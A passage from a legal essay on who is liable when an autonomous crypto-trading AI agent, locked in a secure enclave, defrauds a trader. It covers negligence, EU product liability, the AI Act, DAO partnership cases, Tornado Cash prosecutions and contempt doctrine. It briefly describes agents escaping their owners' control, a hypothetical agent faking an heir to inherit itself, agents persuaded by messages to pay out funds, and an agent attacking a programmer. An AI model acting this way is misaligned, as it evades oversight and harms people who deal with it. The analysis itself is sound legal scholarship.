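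The users objected that the Treasury could blacklist Tornado Cash again. On April 28 the trial judge ruled that the original listing had been unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it, according to MLex's *Tornado Cash sanctions designation was unlawful, US judge rules* (2025). A Florida court had disagreed in 2023, holding that the programs were the property of an association. An appeals court later vacated the Florida decision at the request of both sides, according to CryptoSlate's *US Court vacates Tornado Cash sanctions ruling, orders Florida case dismissal*. Because the delisting had ended the dispute, the appeals court never ruled on whether the programs were property.

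### Agents that outlive their owners

Kemp gave up control on purpose, but an agent can also end up with nobody in control because the person who held its keys died or lost them, or because the members of the organisation that ran it gradually left. Hu and Fangting call such agents feral. They imagine a family who have a death certificate, a will and a court order but no key, while their dead father's agent keeps trading.

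Legally, this agent still has an owner. When a person dies, title to their property passes under the will or, if there is no will, to relatives in an order fixed by law, even if nobody can find the passwords. The father's heirs would own the coins in the agent's wallet, just as Howells may own his bitcoin, but like him they would be unable to get at the coins.

Hu and Fangting's story begins by assuming that owning an agent means only holding its key. This is a fair description of how a blockchain works, since the software cannot detect that an owner has died. They respond with an invented technical standard, dated 2035, meant to keep control of an agent with its legal owner. Every agent must have a human owner and a named heir. Once a registry has confirmed the owner's death, the heir has a limited time to claim the agent. If the heir does not claim it, verified humans vote on a new owner,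 and if too few of them vote, the agent passes to a commons modelled on *bona vacantia*.

Hu and Fangting then try to break their own rules. In one attack, thieves bribe the registry's witnesses to declare a living owner dead. A contract that hands over a valuable agent when a certain person dies gives somebody a reason to kill that person. In the last attack, an agent hires people to pass the identity checks, invents a human heir and inherits itself. Hu and Fangting played out these attacks with the help of language models, as a thought experiment and not as evidence of what agents do. Still, the attacks are a reason to be wary of letting software transfer control automatically. A probate court is slower, but an owner wrongly declared dead can ask it to reverse the mistake.

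If Kemp died, her heirs would inherit her copyright in Magpie's program and whatever share of the wallet was hers, subject to the trader's claim. They would not get the key, because she never had it. They might not want an agent with a history of fraud, and heirs can usually refuse an inheritance. Hu and Fangting leave open what should happen to an agent that nobody will accept. In England, if no relative was entitled to Kemp's estate, the Crown would take it.

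## Liability for having launched the agent

A court can order Kemp to pay $60,000 from her savings because of how she launched Magpie, whether or not she can control it now. Damages and punishment are based on what a person did. A driver who injures a cyclist with a borrowed car, for example, has to pay damages even though she never owned the car and has since given it back. The pessimist's third premise, that legal remedies depend on an owner who can pay or obey, therefore overstates how much Kemp's ownership of Magpie matters to the trader.

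Nous Research and Teleport set out to prove that no human was controlling the agent "besides setting up the system", and a launcher's liability begins with that setup. The trader still needs a legal ground for the claim, and few rules deal specifically with agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) quotes a payments association's finding that the Asia-Pacific region has no agreed standard for who is liable when an agent exceeds its mandate. For now, the older rules on negligence, defective products, partnerships and crime apply.

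### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the trader must prove that Kemp owed a duty to take reasonable care, that she breached it, and that her breach caused a kind of loss for which courts award damages. The trader does not have to prove that Kemp could have stopped Magpie on the day of the sale.

The lock-out can even count against her. A builder who can correct an agent's mistakes later has less need to find them all before release. American lawyers sometimes express this with a formula from Judge Learned Hand's 1947 opinion in *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a case about a barge that broke loose from its pier. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

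B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. English courts weigh the same things less formally.

Suppose there is a 5% chance that Magpie will start selling tokens it cannot deliver. If nobody can stop it, ten buyers lose $60,000 each. If Kemp can switch it off after the first complaint, only one buyer loses $60,000. The switch cuts the expected loss from $30,000 to $3,000, so leaving it out is careless if adding it would have cost less than $27,000. Kemp could reply that a switch would have frightened customers away. That lost business counts as a cost, but it would be smaller if the switch gave her no way to take Magpie's money.

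This argument helps later buyers more than the first, because a switch would have come too late to prevent the first loss. If the trader was Magpie's first victim, they should instead point to a precaution that would have prevented that loss. For example, Kemp could have made Magpie sell only through a blockchain program that hands over the payment and the tokens at the same moment.

Kemp's strongest argument, which doesn't depend on the enclave, is that the trader lost only money. Courts in England and the United States are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to property. Since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1964), English judges have made an exception where a defendant takes responsibility for a statement and someone else reasonably relies on it. Kemp might fall within the exception if she told traders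 that the enclave made Magpie safe to deal with. Builders lock themselves out largely to win customers' trust, so many of them will have said something similar.

### Product liability

A claimant in product liability does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Under the EU's new product liability directive, Directive 2024/2853, the claimant must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. The directive expressly includes software and covers products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. tee_hee_he, Spore.fun and Freysa appeared earlier, so the 1985 directive applies to them, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether that directive covers software.

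If Kemp launched Magpie in the EU in 2027, she would be its manufacturer under the directive, a term that includes anyone who develops a product and puts it into use. Publishing the code would probably not exempt her, because the directive excludes free and open-source software only when people develop or supply it outside a commercial activity, and Magpie sells tokens.

The lock-out matters because of what the directive calls the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has this control for as long as it can supply software updates, itself or through somebody else. It also has control over any change to the product that it makes or authorises.

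| Question for the court | If Kemp can still update Magpie | If she gave up that power at launch |
|---|---|---|
| At what moment must Magpie have been safe enough? | When it left her control, perhaps years later | At launch |
| Is she liable for a defect that arose after launch? | Yes, if it came from an update, or from the lack of a necessary one | Probably not |
| When can she plead that nobody could have discovered the defect? | If science could not have revealed it at any time while she had control | If science could not have revealed it at launch |

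So a complete lock-out does reduce Kemp's liability. If someone discovers a new way of manipulating language models a year after the launch, she is not liable for failing to protect Magpie against it. Spore.fun's developers would have been in a weaker position under these rules, because they wrote two rounds of patches within a few months, so they could evidently supply updates.

But she remains liable for defects that Magpie had from the start, and a claimant can describe many later failures that way. The directive's preamble states that a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. A claimant could also argue that releasing an agent nobody can repair is itself a defect.

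The enclave may even provide some of the claimant's evidence. American claimants must prove that nobody substantially altered the product after it left the manufacturer, as Krook notes in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026). This is often hard to prove for software, which changes constantly. A locked agent's measurement can show that the program that caused the harm was the one its builder released, but not what strangers have since added to the agent's memory.

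The trader cannot recover $60,000 under these rules because the loss is purely financial. The directive compensates people for injury, damage to property and the loss of data they do not use professionally, but it excludes purely financial loss. American courts also generally refuse compensation for such loss in product liability cases. If a bug in Magpie had wiped a customer's family photographs, the customer would have a better claim under the directive than the trader does.

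### Provider and deployer under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider is someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name or trademark. Kemp became Magpie's provider by launching it, and the definition does not require her to keep control afterwards. She would therefore have had to design Magpie to tell people they were dealing with an AI, which she could do before the lock-out.

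The Act defines a deployer more narrowly than everyday usage does, as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices explain authority as taking responsibility for the decision to deploy a system and for how it is used. Kemp decided to deploy Magpie, but it is harder to say whether she is responsible for how it operates now. She could argue that she stopped being a deployer when she could no longer direct it. A regulator could reply that she still rents the server and chose to let Magpie run unsupervised.

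She gains little by winning that argument, because she would still be the provider. Anonymity would protect her better. The Act's exemptions for open-source software assume an identifiable provider, as Hu and Rong point out, and do not mention pseudonymous developers or self-supporting agents.

The Act provides for fines, which do not go to victims. The Commission had proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

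### Launching as a group

Under partnership law, a launcher may have to pay for somebody else's mistake. In England and most American states, people who carry on a business together for profit are partners even if they never signed anything or thought of themselves as partners. Each partner can be personally liable for wrongs committed in the course of the business. Kemp has no partners if she launched Magpie alone, but if she launched it with four friends and they shared the profits, the trader could try to recover the whole $60,000 from whichever of them had it.

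The closest cases involve decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which token holders vote on how to run software and a common fund. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner built bZx, a platform for lending and trading cryptocurrency, and ran it through a company. In August 2021 they transferred control to a DAO, later renamed Ooki DAO. Kistner told users that regulators would find the founders could do nothing, because "we've given it all to the community".

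It did not work. In September 2022 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), a US regulator, settled with Bean, Kistner and their company for $250,000 over illegal leveraged trading on the platform. Because the founders had voted with their tokens, the CFTC treated them as members of the DAO who were personally responsible for its violations. On the same day it sued the DAO, and delivered the court papers through a help chat box and an online forum. William Orrick, a federal judge in California, told the CFTC to serve the founders as well, and later ruled that the DAO was an unincorporated association that could be sued. In June 2023 he ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and banned it from trading.

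*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* is a limited precedent because the DAO never appeared in court, although several crypto organisations argued that the CFTC had not served it properly. CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger also dissented from the decision to bring the case. She objected to making people liable for having voted and argued that this would discourage the members most interested in running a DAO responsibly.

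In 2021 a hacker tricked a bZx developer into giving up access to private keys and stole about $55 million. Some of the platform's customers separately sued for negligence. In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), another federal judge in California found it plausible that the token holders were partners and let the claim proceed.

*Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) took the idea further. Lido pools its users' ether to earn rewards from the Ethereum network. Andrew Samuels bought Lido's tokens, lost money on them, and sued Lido and four of its investors for selling unregistered securities. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled that Lido could be sued because people ran it, made decisions and paid staff, rejecting its defenders' argument that it was only software. He held that Samuels had plausibly alleged that Lido was a general partnership. Three of the investors, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, had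 to stay in the case as alleged partners because Samuels claimed that they had helped run Lido. The judge dismissed the claim against the fourth, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not adequately alleged that it did so. At this stage, the judge did not decide whether the three remaining investors were in fact partners.

In all these cases, people kept making decisions after the supposed handover. This creates a dilemma for builders of locked agents, because a council that can approve repairs makes an agent safer but also makes the council's members look more like partners. If Kemp and her friends gave up all their votes and profit shares, they could argue that they no longer carried on any business. They could still be liable as partners for the launch, since people who leave a partnership usually remain liable for what it did while they belonged to it.

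tee_hee_he's makers would have a simpler answer. They presented the agent as an experiment and denied any connection with the $TEE token. Without a business run for profit, there is no partnership.

### Crime

Serious crimes usually require a guilty state of mind. To convict Kemp of fraud in England, prosecutors would have to prove that she dishonestly made a false statement, knew that it was or might be untrue, and intended to make a gain for herself or cause someone else a loss.

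If she wrote instructions telling Magpie to sell tokens that it would never deliver, being locked out of it would not excuse her. Criminal law has long held people responsible for crimes they commit through others. Krook cites the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. Not knowing it was poisoned, she gave it to their child, who died, and the court convicted Saunders of murder. Acting through a program is an even clearer case, because nobody is inclined to blame the program.

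The difficult case is an agent that starts cheating without being told to. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later discovers that it has built a pyramid scheme. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent cannot legally intend anything, so Krook concludes that none of them is guilty, which is right for crimes that require intent.

Krook also considers a user who orders one crime when the agent commits a worse one of the same kind, and suggests that the user's guilt depends on whether they foresaw that the worse crime was possible. This relies on a 1985 case that the UK Supreme Court rejected in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence from which a jury may infer intention, so launchers in England have somewhat more protection than Krook suggests. Krook would reduce that protection by making users strictly liable for risks that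 are common knowledge.

The convictions of two Tornado Cash developers show that people can be held criminally liable even when they cannot fully stop the service they built. Both men helped build the unchangeable pool programs that the *Van Loon* court held were not property.

In May 2024 a Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev of laundering about $1.2 billion and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. Pertsev argued that he could not control what users did with unchangeable code. The judges found that the code did what he and his co-founders had designed it to do, and that the founders had chosen not to build in effective safeguards against criminals. Pertsev appealed, so the judgment may still change. In February 2025 the courts released him with an electronic tag while he prepared his case.

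In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Despite the name of the crime, prosecutors had by then dropped the claim that he lacked a licence, and argued instead that he had conspired to transmit money he knew was tied to crime. Storm complained that prosecutors wanted to jail him for "a protocol I don't control", but Judge Katherine Polk Failla had ruled before the trial that a person can transmit money without controlling it.

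Storm's case was unresolved in late 2026. His lawyers had asked Failla to acquit him, arguing that his work on software that never held users' money was lawful. Prosecutors replied that he had profited from money laundering, according to yyctrader's *Tornado Cash Developer Roman Storm Awaits Judge's Ruling on Acquittal Bid*. While that request was pending, Failla postponed his retrial on the two remaining charges to April 26, 2027 (The Block, *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027*, 2026). He faces up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $250,000 on the count he was convicted of, according to the DeFi Education Fund, an industry advocacy group.

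The founders still ran a website through which most people used Tornado Cash, and they held tokens that gained value as it grew. Someone who launched an agent but kept no control over it and no share of its profits would be harder to convict. Agents that handle other people's money raise a further problem, because US money-transmission rules apply to whoever operates a service. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* finds it unclear whom those rules would cover if no human directs an agent's transactions.

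Pertsev's five-year prison sentence gives other programmers good reason to worry about building a service like Tornado Cash, even if the Tornado Cash pool programs run forever. Hu and Rong infer from his case that punishment cannot deter, because Tornado Cash kept running while he was in prison. They are right that the sentence did not stop the code, but that does not show that it failed to deter other programmers.

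### The launcher's defences

Kemp might say that she could not have foreseen what Magpie would do, and the history of locked agents gives this some support. Spore.fun's developers did not foresee the snipers or the pranksters. Hu and colleagues found that the people they interviewed had not fully anticipated many of the problems with their agents.

But courts generally ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. As Hu and Rong note, users had taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post offensive messages within hours of its release, years before Spore.fun. Each published failure also weakens the defence. In pashpashpash's *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, a deployer describes keeping an agent away from money and strangers for weeks out of caution, then growing bored and giving it a wallet and an X account. Someone who took such precautions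 would struggle to claim that she could not have foreseen the danger.

Kemp could also argue that the real cause of the loss was a later act by somebody else, known as an intervening cause. This is a strong defence for tee_hee_he's makers against anyone who lost money on the $TEE token, since a stranger created it. It is weaker if a careful builder would have guarded against what the stranger did. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers left seven young offenders unsupervised on an island, and the boys damaged a yacht while trying to escape. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable even though the boys caused the damage. If a prankster persuaded Magpie to cheat the trader, Kemp would be in a similar position to the officers. She could hardly call Magpie's decision an intervening cause, because the claim against her is that she released something likely to make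 such decisions.

Some launchers will say that they only published code, and that publishing code is speech. American courts protect source code as expression, but Failla refused to dismiss the charges against Storm on this ground, reasoning that what code does when it runs is not speech. Two weeks after Storm's conviction, a senior Justice Department official, Matthew Galeotti, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime. The defence would suit a programmer who posted Magpie's code online and never ran it, but Kemp rented a server, opened an X account and started the program.

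In practice, anonymity protects a deployer better than any of these defences. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent running on the open-source framework OpenClaw that publicly attacked a volunteer programmer after he rejected its code. The agent had a name and a public identity, but it could not be sued, and nobody could identify its operator. An enclave does not make its deployer anonymous. A deployer who is completely locked out can still be easy to find if they paid for the server by card. *SoK* (2026), a review of the security of agents that handle money, suggests addressing anonymity by requiring deployers to prove their legal identity before launch.

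One developer took a view contrary to all these defences, telling Hu and colleagues that because the team controlled its agent's "liveliness", "legally we remain responsible for whatever it does". That goes further than most courts would. Being able to stop a harm does not normally make a person liable for it, but someone who created a danger and can still end it is expected to act. If Kemp learns of the fraud and keeps paying for Magpie's server, the next victim will have a much better claim than the trader.

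Builders who can no longer switch an agent off are not responsible for failing to stop it, but they can still be liable for having launched it. The developer's reasoning could also mislead them into thinking they have no responsibility at all.

### The trader's $60,000

The trader's prospects against Kemp depend more on what she knew and said than on whether she can open the wallet.

| Ground | What would decide the claim | Effect of the lock-out |
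|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Whether Kemp vouched for Magpie, since the loss is purely financial | Raises the care she had to take before launch |
| Product liability | Nothing, because the loss is of the wrong kind | Protects her from claims over later defects |
| Partnership | Whether she launched Magpie with others for profit | Helps her only if she gave up her votes and profits too |
| Fraud | Whether she knew that the offers were or might be false | Little, if she planned the fraud before launch |

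If Kemp planned the fraud, the trader can sue her for deceit and report her to the police. A deceit claim can cover purely financial loss, and a criminal court may order her to pay compensation.

If Kemp was honest, the trader's best claim against her is probably for breach of contract. Magpie cannot be a party to a contract, so a court might well treat Kemp as the seller, as it would treat the owner of a vending machine. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court looked at what a trading program's programmer had known and intended to decide what its user knew about wildly mispriced cryptocurrency sales. Those programs followed fixed rules, however, and a court might hesitate to hold Kemp to an offer that a language model made up. If it did hold her to the offer, she would not be excused because she couldn't send the tokens, since a seller who cannot deliver owes damages.

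If there was no contract, the trader could ask for the money back because Kemp received it and gave nothing in return. Kemp could plausibly argue that the $60,000 has not made her any richer because she cannot open the wallet that holds it. A judge might answer that she chose the arrangement and would have profited from it if Magpie's trades had raised the price of a token she held.

*The Agent Economy* (2026) describes a simpler rule that would make an agent's human creator or operator fully liable for its actions, though it warns that these sponsors would then keep tight control of their agents. Under such a rule, the trader would not have to argue over the grounds for Kemp's liability, but Kemp might still have too little money to pay. Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register whose highest tier would require a bond, so that money would be set aside before anything went wrong.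 Kemp posted no bond, so if she has $20,000 in savings, a judgment against her for the full sum would leave the trader $40,000 short, even though Magpie's wallet holds $90,000.

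## Court orders the deployer cannot carry out

The trader could get the missing $40,000 if a judge ordered Kemp to send it from Magpie's wallet. The trader might also want an order to stop Magpie before it cheats somebody else. A court order to do something, or to stop doing it, is an injunction. Regulators issue similar orders when they make a company recall a product, which for software usually means repairing it or switching it off.

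Kemp can pay damages even if she has no power over Magpie, but an injunction is useless if she can't obey it. The pessimist's third premise, that legal remedies depend on an owner who can pay or obey, is therefore harder to dismiss for injunctions than for damages.

### Why an order might fail

Hu, Rong and Tay (2025), in *Is Decentralized Artificial Intelligence Governable?*, name four "invalidities", or reasons why ordinary regulation fails against agents like Magpie. Hu and colleagues summarise them as follows:

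1. Territorial: the agent runs on a network that crosses borders, so no single country's laws fully apply to it.
2. Technical: the agent's design resists outside control.
3. Enforcement: regulators may find and punish the people who launched the agent and still be unable to stop it.
4. Accountability: the agent is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it or charge it with a crime.

Hu (2025) compares the resilience of such systems to that of a spreading virus, and calls them "ungovernable" in the conventional sense.

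In *Sovereign Agents*, Hu and Rong argue that a court would have no more success with the businesses whose equipment the agent uses than with the deployer. They divide the system into six layers, from undersea cables up to the agent itself. Accountability "systematically evaporates", they say, because the operators at each layer have a good reason not to answer for what happens on the layer above.

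In their later paper on governing decentralised AI, Hu and Rong sort these failures into the accountability gap, where a judge has nobody to address an order to, and the incapacitation gap, where the order has no effect. They argue that legal rules work only if there is an identifiable person to hold responsible, others can see whether that person complies, a court has authority over them, and their compliance changes what the system does. If Kemp is honest and wants to refund the trader, the first three conditions may hold, but Kemp's compliance still cannot change what the system does with the money in the wallet.

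### Does accountability disappear at every layer?

Hu and Rong's reasoning is more convincing for some layers than for others.

| Layer | Why its operators would not be accountable | How far the reason goes |
|---|---|---|
| Cables | They carry data without regard to its content | Convincing, since blocking a cable would cut off everybody else too |
| Internet routing | Providers pass on encrypted data that they can't read | A provider can still disconnect a particular server |
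| Blockchain | The computers that maintain it process every valid payment | Convincing for ether, since no single operator can reverse a payment |
| Server marketplace | The host can't see what is running in an enclave | The host can still switch the machine off |
| Enclave | The chip maker can't get in remotely | Convincing, unless the chip has a flaw |
| Agent | It is not a legal person | This does not protect the person who launched it |

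A host in the server marketplace can obey an order to unplug a particular machine, even if it can't see what the program running there is doing. Hu and Rong are right that the host can't obey an order to block only Magpie's fraudulent offers, because it can't tell them from honest ones. But they wrongly treat being unable to see what a program is doing as being unable to stop it.

The six layers also leave out the model company, the platform X, and Kemp herself. Hu and Rong write that no platform can remove such agents, but in the same paper they describe Truth Terminal's X account as a single point of failure.

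The four invalidities are also less serious when everybody knows who the deployer is. A judge where Kemp lives has authority over her even if Magpie's server is abroad. Hu and Rong worry that enclaves make it hard to tell whether anyone is complying with an order, but a payment from Magpie's wallet would be visible on the blockchain. The enforcement problem remains, because jailing Kemp would not help the judge get the ether.

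If Kemp were anonymous, there would be a real accountability gap, because a judge can't jail someone nobody can find. Courts have let claimants serve legal papers on unknown people by sending a token to their crypto wallets, but as Hu and Rong note, this does not identify the recipients.

### What a judge could order Kemp to do

Kemp can stop Magpie by cancelling its server, so she could obey an injunction to end the fraud. But shutting Magpie down for good could make the $90,000 impossible to recover. The trader might prefer an order that Kemp keep paying for the server until someone has tried to get the money out, but Magpie could cheat more people in the meantime. A judge would have to weigh the trader's hope of a refund against the danger to future customers.

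Removing Magpie's existing posts would be harder because Kemp no longer has the X password. One builder told Hu and colleagues that agents on the builder's app had published material that broke the community's norms and could not be deleted.

A judge could also make Kemp disclose what she knows. When Judge Harris, in Washington, held the businessman Paul Bilzerian in contempt for failing to pay what he owed, the order required him to start paying $5,000 a month and give a sworn account of his assets, including those in an offshore trust, according to the US markets regulator, the SEC. He also had to hand over four years of tax returns and the documents that governed his companies and trusts. Kemp could provide the equivalent without the wallet key: Magpie's source code, its secret settings, the server contract and the names of anyone who can approve an update.

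The order to pay $60,000 from her savings differs because it creates a debt. If she doesn't pay, the trader can ask the court to seize her property, but American judges generally can't jail her to make her pay. In *CFTC v. Escobio* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, cancelled a contempt ruling against a company's chief executive, holding that the restitution he owed was a money judgment, which the government had to collect under a debt-collection statute.

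### Contempt of court

A person who disobeys a court order may be in contempt of court. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience, while civil contempt pressures a person to obey, usually through daily fines or jail. American judges can jail a person until he complies, but English judges must set a fixed term of no more than two years.

Civil contempt makes sense only if the person can end it by obeying. At a hearing on child support, the North Dakota Senate Judiciary Committee (1999) heard the usual explanation, that the person has to "hold the keys to the jail cell". Someone who can't obey the order therefore has a defence of impossibility.

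The best precedent for Kemp is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Maggio v. Zeitz* (1948). Joseph Maggio ran a camera company that went bankrupt. A court found that he had taken some of its inventory and ordered him to hand over the goods or the proceeds. When he did not, a judge ordered him jailed. The appeals judges knew he could not comply but upheld the jail order, writing that they had to "keep a straight face and pretend that he can".

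The Supreme Court set the ruling aside. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that putting property out of reach may be a crime, but that such conduct, however bad, doesn't justify an order that is impossible to perform. He added that using such an order to make a person's friends and relatives pay for his freedom would be an abuse. So a judge who believed Kemp couldn't open the wallet should not jail her in the hope that her friends would pay the $40,000.

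When the case went back to the trial court, the judge in *In re Luma Camera Service Inc* (1949) accepted that Maggio could not comply, although Maggio had never explained what had happened to the goods.

Later courts did not always accept a claim of inability so easily. In *United States v. Rylander* (1983), the tax authorities wanted the records of two companies of which Rylander was president. He swore that he didn't have them, then refused to answer questions about it, citing his right not to incriminate himself. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed that present inability to comply is a defence, but held that the defendant must produce evidence of it. The trial judge could ignore Rylander's sworn denial because he had refused to be questioned about it.

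The Court also held that Rylander could not argue at the contempt hearing that he had lacked the records when the original order was made. Kemp should therefore explain the lock-out as soon as the trader asks for an order. If she stays silent and the judge orders her to send the ether, she may later have to show that something has changed since the order.

### Two offshore trusts

People were locking themselves out of their own assets long before secure enclaves existed. In an offshore asset-protection trust, a person transfers money to a trustee in a country whose courts ignore foreign judgments. The trust document requires the trustee to refuse any request made under pressure from a court. The person can then tell a judge at home that he has asked for the money and the trustee won't send it.

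Michael and Denyse Anderson set up such a trust in the Cook Islands in July 1995. After April 1997, they began selling shares in the profits from television advertisements. The investment was a Ponzi scheme, which paid earlier investors with money from later ones. The Andersons' company kept an estimated $6.3 million in commissions. In April 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US consumer protection agency, sued the couple, and a judge ordered them to bring their foreign assets back to the United States.

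The Andersons faxed their trustee, asking it to comply with the court's order. It replied that the order was an "event of duress", removed them as co-trustees and kept the money. On June 17, 1998, the judge jailed them. He released them that December, although he found that they were still in contempt.

In *FTC v. Affordable Media, LLC* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt ruling because the Andersons had never given up control of their trust. They were its "protectors", with the power to certify that no event of duress had occurred. When the FTC pointed this out in court, they immediately tried to resign as protectors, which the judges took as a sign that they knew the position gave them control. They had earlier obtained more than $1 million from the trust to pay their taxes.

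Stephen Lawrence, an options trader, put an estimated $7 million into a trust in January 1991. Two months later, arbitrators ordered him to pay $20.4 million. He eventually went bankrupt, and in 1999 a judge ordered him to turn over the trust's assets to pay his creditors. Lawrence replied that he was no longer a beneficiary. The judge fined him $10,000 a day and sent him to jail that October.

In *In Re Stephan Jay Lawrence* (2002), the Eleventh Circuit upheld Lawrence's detention because he had kept the right to appoint new trustees, who could have made him a beneficiary again and given him everything in the trust. He spent more than six years in jail, according to Alper Law's *Lawrence v. Goldberg*.

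Jail did not reliably produce the money in these cases or in similar ones.

| Person | What the judge wanted | Time in jail | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and Denyse Anderson | The assets in their trust | About six months | Accounts differ on whether any money came back |
| Stephen Lawrence | The assets in a $7 million trust | More than six years | He had not complied when he lost his appeal in 2002 |
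| Martin Armstrong | Almost $15 million in assets | Seven years | The judge ended his detention for contempt in 2007 |
| Zulmai Nazarzai | $360,540 | Six years | The judge freed him in 2016 |

Alper Law's *FTC v. Affordable Media Case Analysis* reports that the FTC sued the Andersons' trustee in the Cook Islands and that the trustee handed over $1.2 million in December 2002. But Harris writes in *FTC v. Affordable Media* that the trust's assets were never recovered. Both are lawyers who sell such trusts, so they benefit if the trust seems to have protected its assets. Even if Alper Law is right, the FTC recovered less than 5% of its $26.6 million judgment.

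Armstrong, an investment adviser, said he didn't have the assets. His judge ended the detention because it had no prospect of making him comply (James, *Judge Ends Seven-Year Civil Contempt Incarceration*, 2007). Armstrong then began a five-year sentence for fraud (ABA Journal, *Seven-Year Contempt Confinement Ends*). Nazarzai's judge freed him but still maintained that he had not proved he was unable to pay (Cuniff, *Judge frees man he held on civil contempt for six years*, 2016).

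### An impossibility of one's own making

Judges are suspicious of people who arrange in advance to be unable to obey court orders. The Ninth Circuit held that anyone who relies on an offshore trust faces an especially heavy burden of proving that they cannot comply, because their request to the trustee may be a sham. The court doubted that the defendants, the Andersons, would have had a defence even if they had proved that compliance was impossible, but it left that question open.

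The Eleventh Circuit also held that Lawrence would have no defence even if he couldn't get the money, because he had created the impossibility himself. Taken literally, this rule would cover Kemp too, who chose to run Magpie in an enclave.

But the rule is hard to square with *Maggio*, in which the Supreme Court said that past misconduct can't justify an order to do the impossible. The outcome also didn't depend on the rule, because the Eleventh Circuit had already decided that Lawrence could get the money. The Eleventh Circuit also warned that detention for civil contempt "cannot last forever", and that a judge must release a person once it is clear that jail will not make him comply. Even if a judge applied the rule to Kemp, jail could not coerce her if she could prove on the first day that she would never be able to open the wallet.

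Kemp might also point out that she locked herself out before anybody had complained. Lawrence made a similar argument, but the judges rejected it because he had set up his trust while expecting to lose the arbitration, so his motive mattered more than the date. The Andersons set up their trust almost two years before they took part in the fraud, and the Ninth Circuit still treated the trust as a device for frustrating American courts.

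The Florida law firm Donlevy-Rosen & Rosen, which also sets up such trusts, promises that nobody will go to jail over a well-drafted trust made when no court order is pending or expected. The Andersons' case counts against that promise, although the firm could reply that their trust was badly drafted.

Kemp has a better explanation than the Andersons or Lawrence. She locked herself out to win customers' trust, a motive unrelated to courts, and her advertisements for Magpie would be evidence of that. But if she had told customers that no judge could touch the wallet, the trader's lawyer would certainly quote her.

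Timing would matter much more if she locked herself out after the trader complained. If a judge had already frozen the money, moving it into an enclave would break that order, and she could be punished for criminal contempt. The Department of Justice's *Defenses—Inability Versus Refusal to Comply*, part of an archived manual for prosecutors, says inability to comply is a complete defence to criminal contempt only when it is in good faith.

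### A trustee and a program

An offshore trustee is a person or company, so it can change its mind. It might give in if the client begged from jail, if the FTC sued it, or if bad publicity threatened its business. The judge therefore had some reason to think that pressure on the Andersons would produce the money, even if they could not simply demand it.

Jailing Kemp will not make Magpie's enclave release the key. But the program inside the enclave may let a language model choose whom to pay, and a message can change the model's choice. Freysa sent its whole prize fund to a player whose message persuaded it. Kemp can message Magpie on X, like anybody else, and ask it to refund the trader. The Eleventh Circuit required Lawrence to make all reasonable efforts in good faith, so a judge could fairly expect Kemp to send that message before claiming that she cannot comply.

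If Kemp owns the server, the trader might argue that she should also let an expert try to break into it. The equipment for a known attack would cost far less than the wallet holds. A judge might hesitate to call this a reasonable effort, since a failed attempt could destroy the only key, but Kemp would find it hard to say that the money was completely out of reach. If she rents the server, she would have no right to open it.

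The trust cases are also a poor guide to a perfect lock-out because the Andersons and Lawrence had kept some power over the money. They are a better guide to the agents people have actually built. Spore.fun's developers apparently had a kill switch, and Freysa's committee could approve new code. Both groups would be in much the same position as the Andersons, and a judge could order them to use the power they had. tee_hee_he's makers could not have logged in to its X account in the first week, but a judge could have waited until the program gave them the password.

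### What attestation could prove to a judge

A defendant who pleads impossibility has to show "categorically and in detail" why she can't comply. Kemp could do this better than most. Rylander offered only his word, and Maggio never explained where the goods went. Kemp could point to the money on the blockchain, use an attestation to show that the published program is running in a genuine enclave, and ask an independent expert to confirm that the program never reveals its key.

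The judge should ask for a new attestation report, because an old one may describe an arrangement that has since ended. To show that the report is new, an expert could choose a random number and send it to the program to include in the report. This works only if Kemp designed the program to accept such requests.

The expert would read the code much as the judges read the Andersons' trust document, looking for powers that Kemp had kept. A hidden command that let her withdraw ether would be strong evidence that she could obey the order. But the most important power might be outside the agent's own program. If a separate key service can give Magpie's key to a new program, the expert would also need to examine that service and find out who can approve updates.

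The hardware cannot certify some important facts, such as whether Kemp had an arrangement with the person who approves updates or whether somebody had already broken the chip. The judge would have to question Kemp about these, and if she refused to answer, as Rylander did, the certificate might not be enough.

Strong evidence of the lock-out could also hurt her. It would prove that she can't open the wallet, but also that she arranged this deliberately and in detail. She could therefore lose the defence under the Eleventh Circuit's rule on self-created impossibility, although *Maggio* should still keep her out of jail because she can't comply. The judge would probably turn to what she can still do, such as ending the server contract.

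### Ordering a stop before launch

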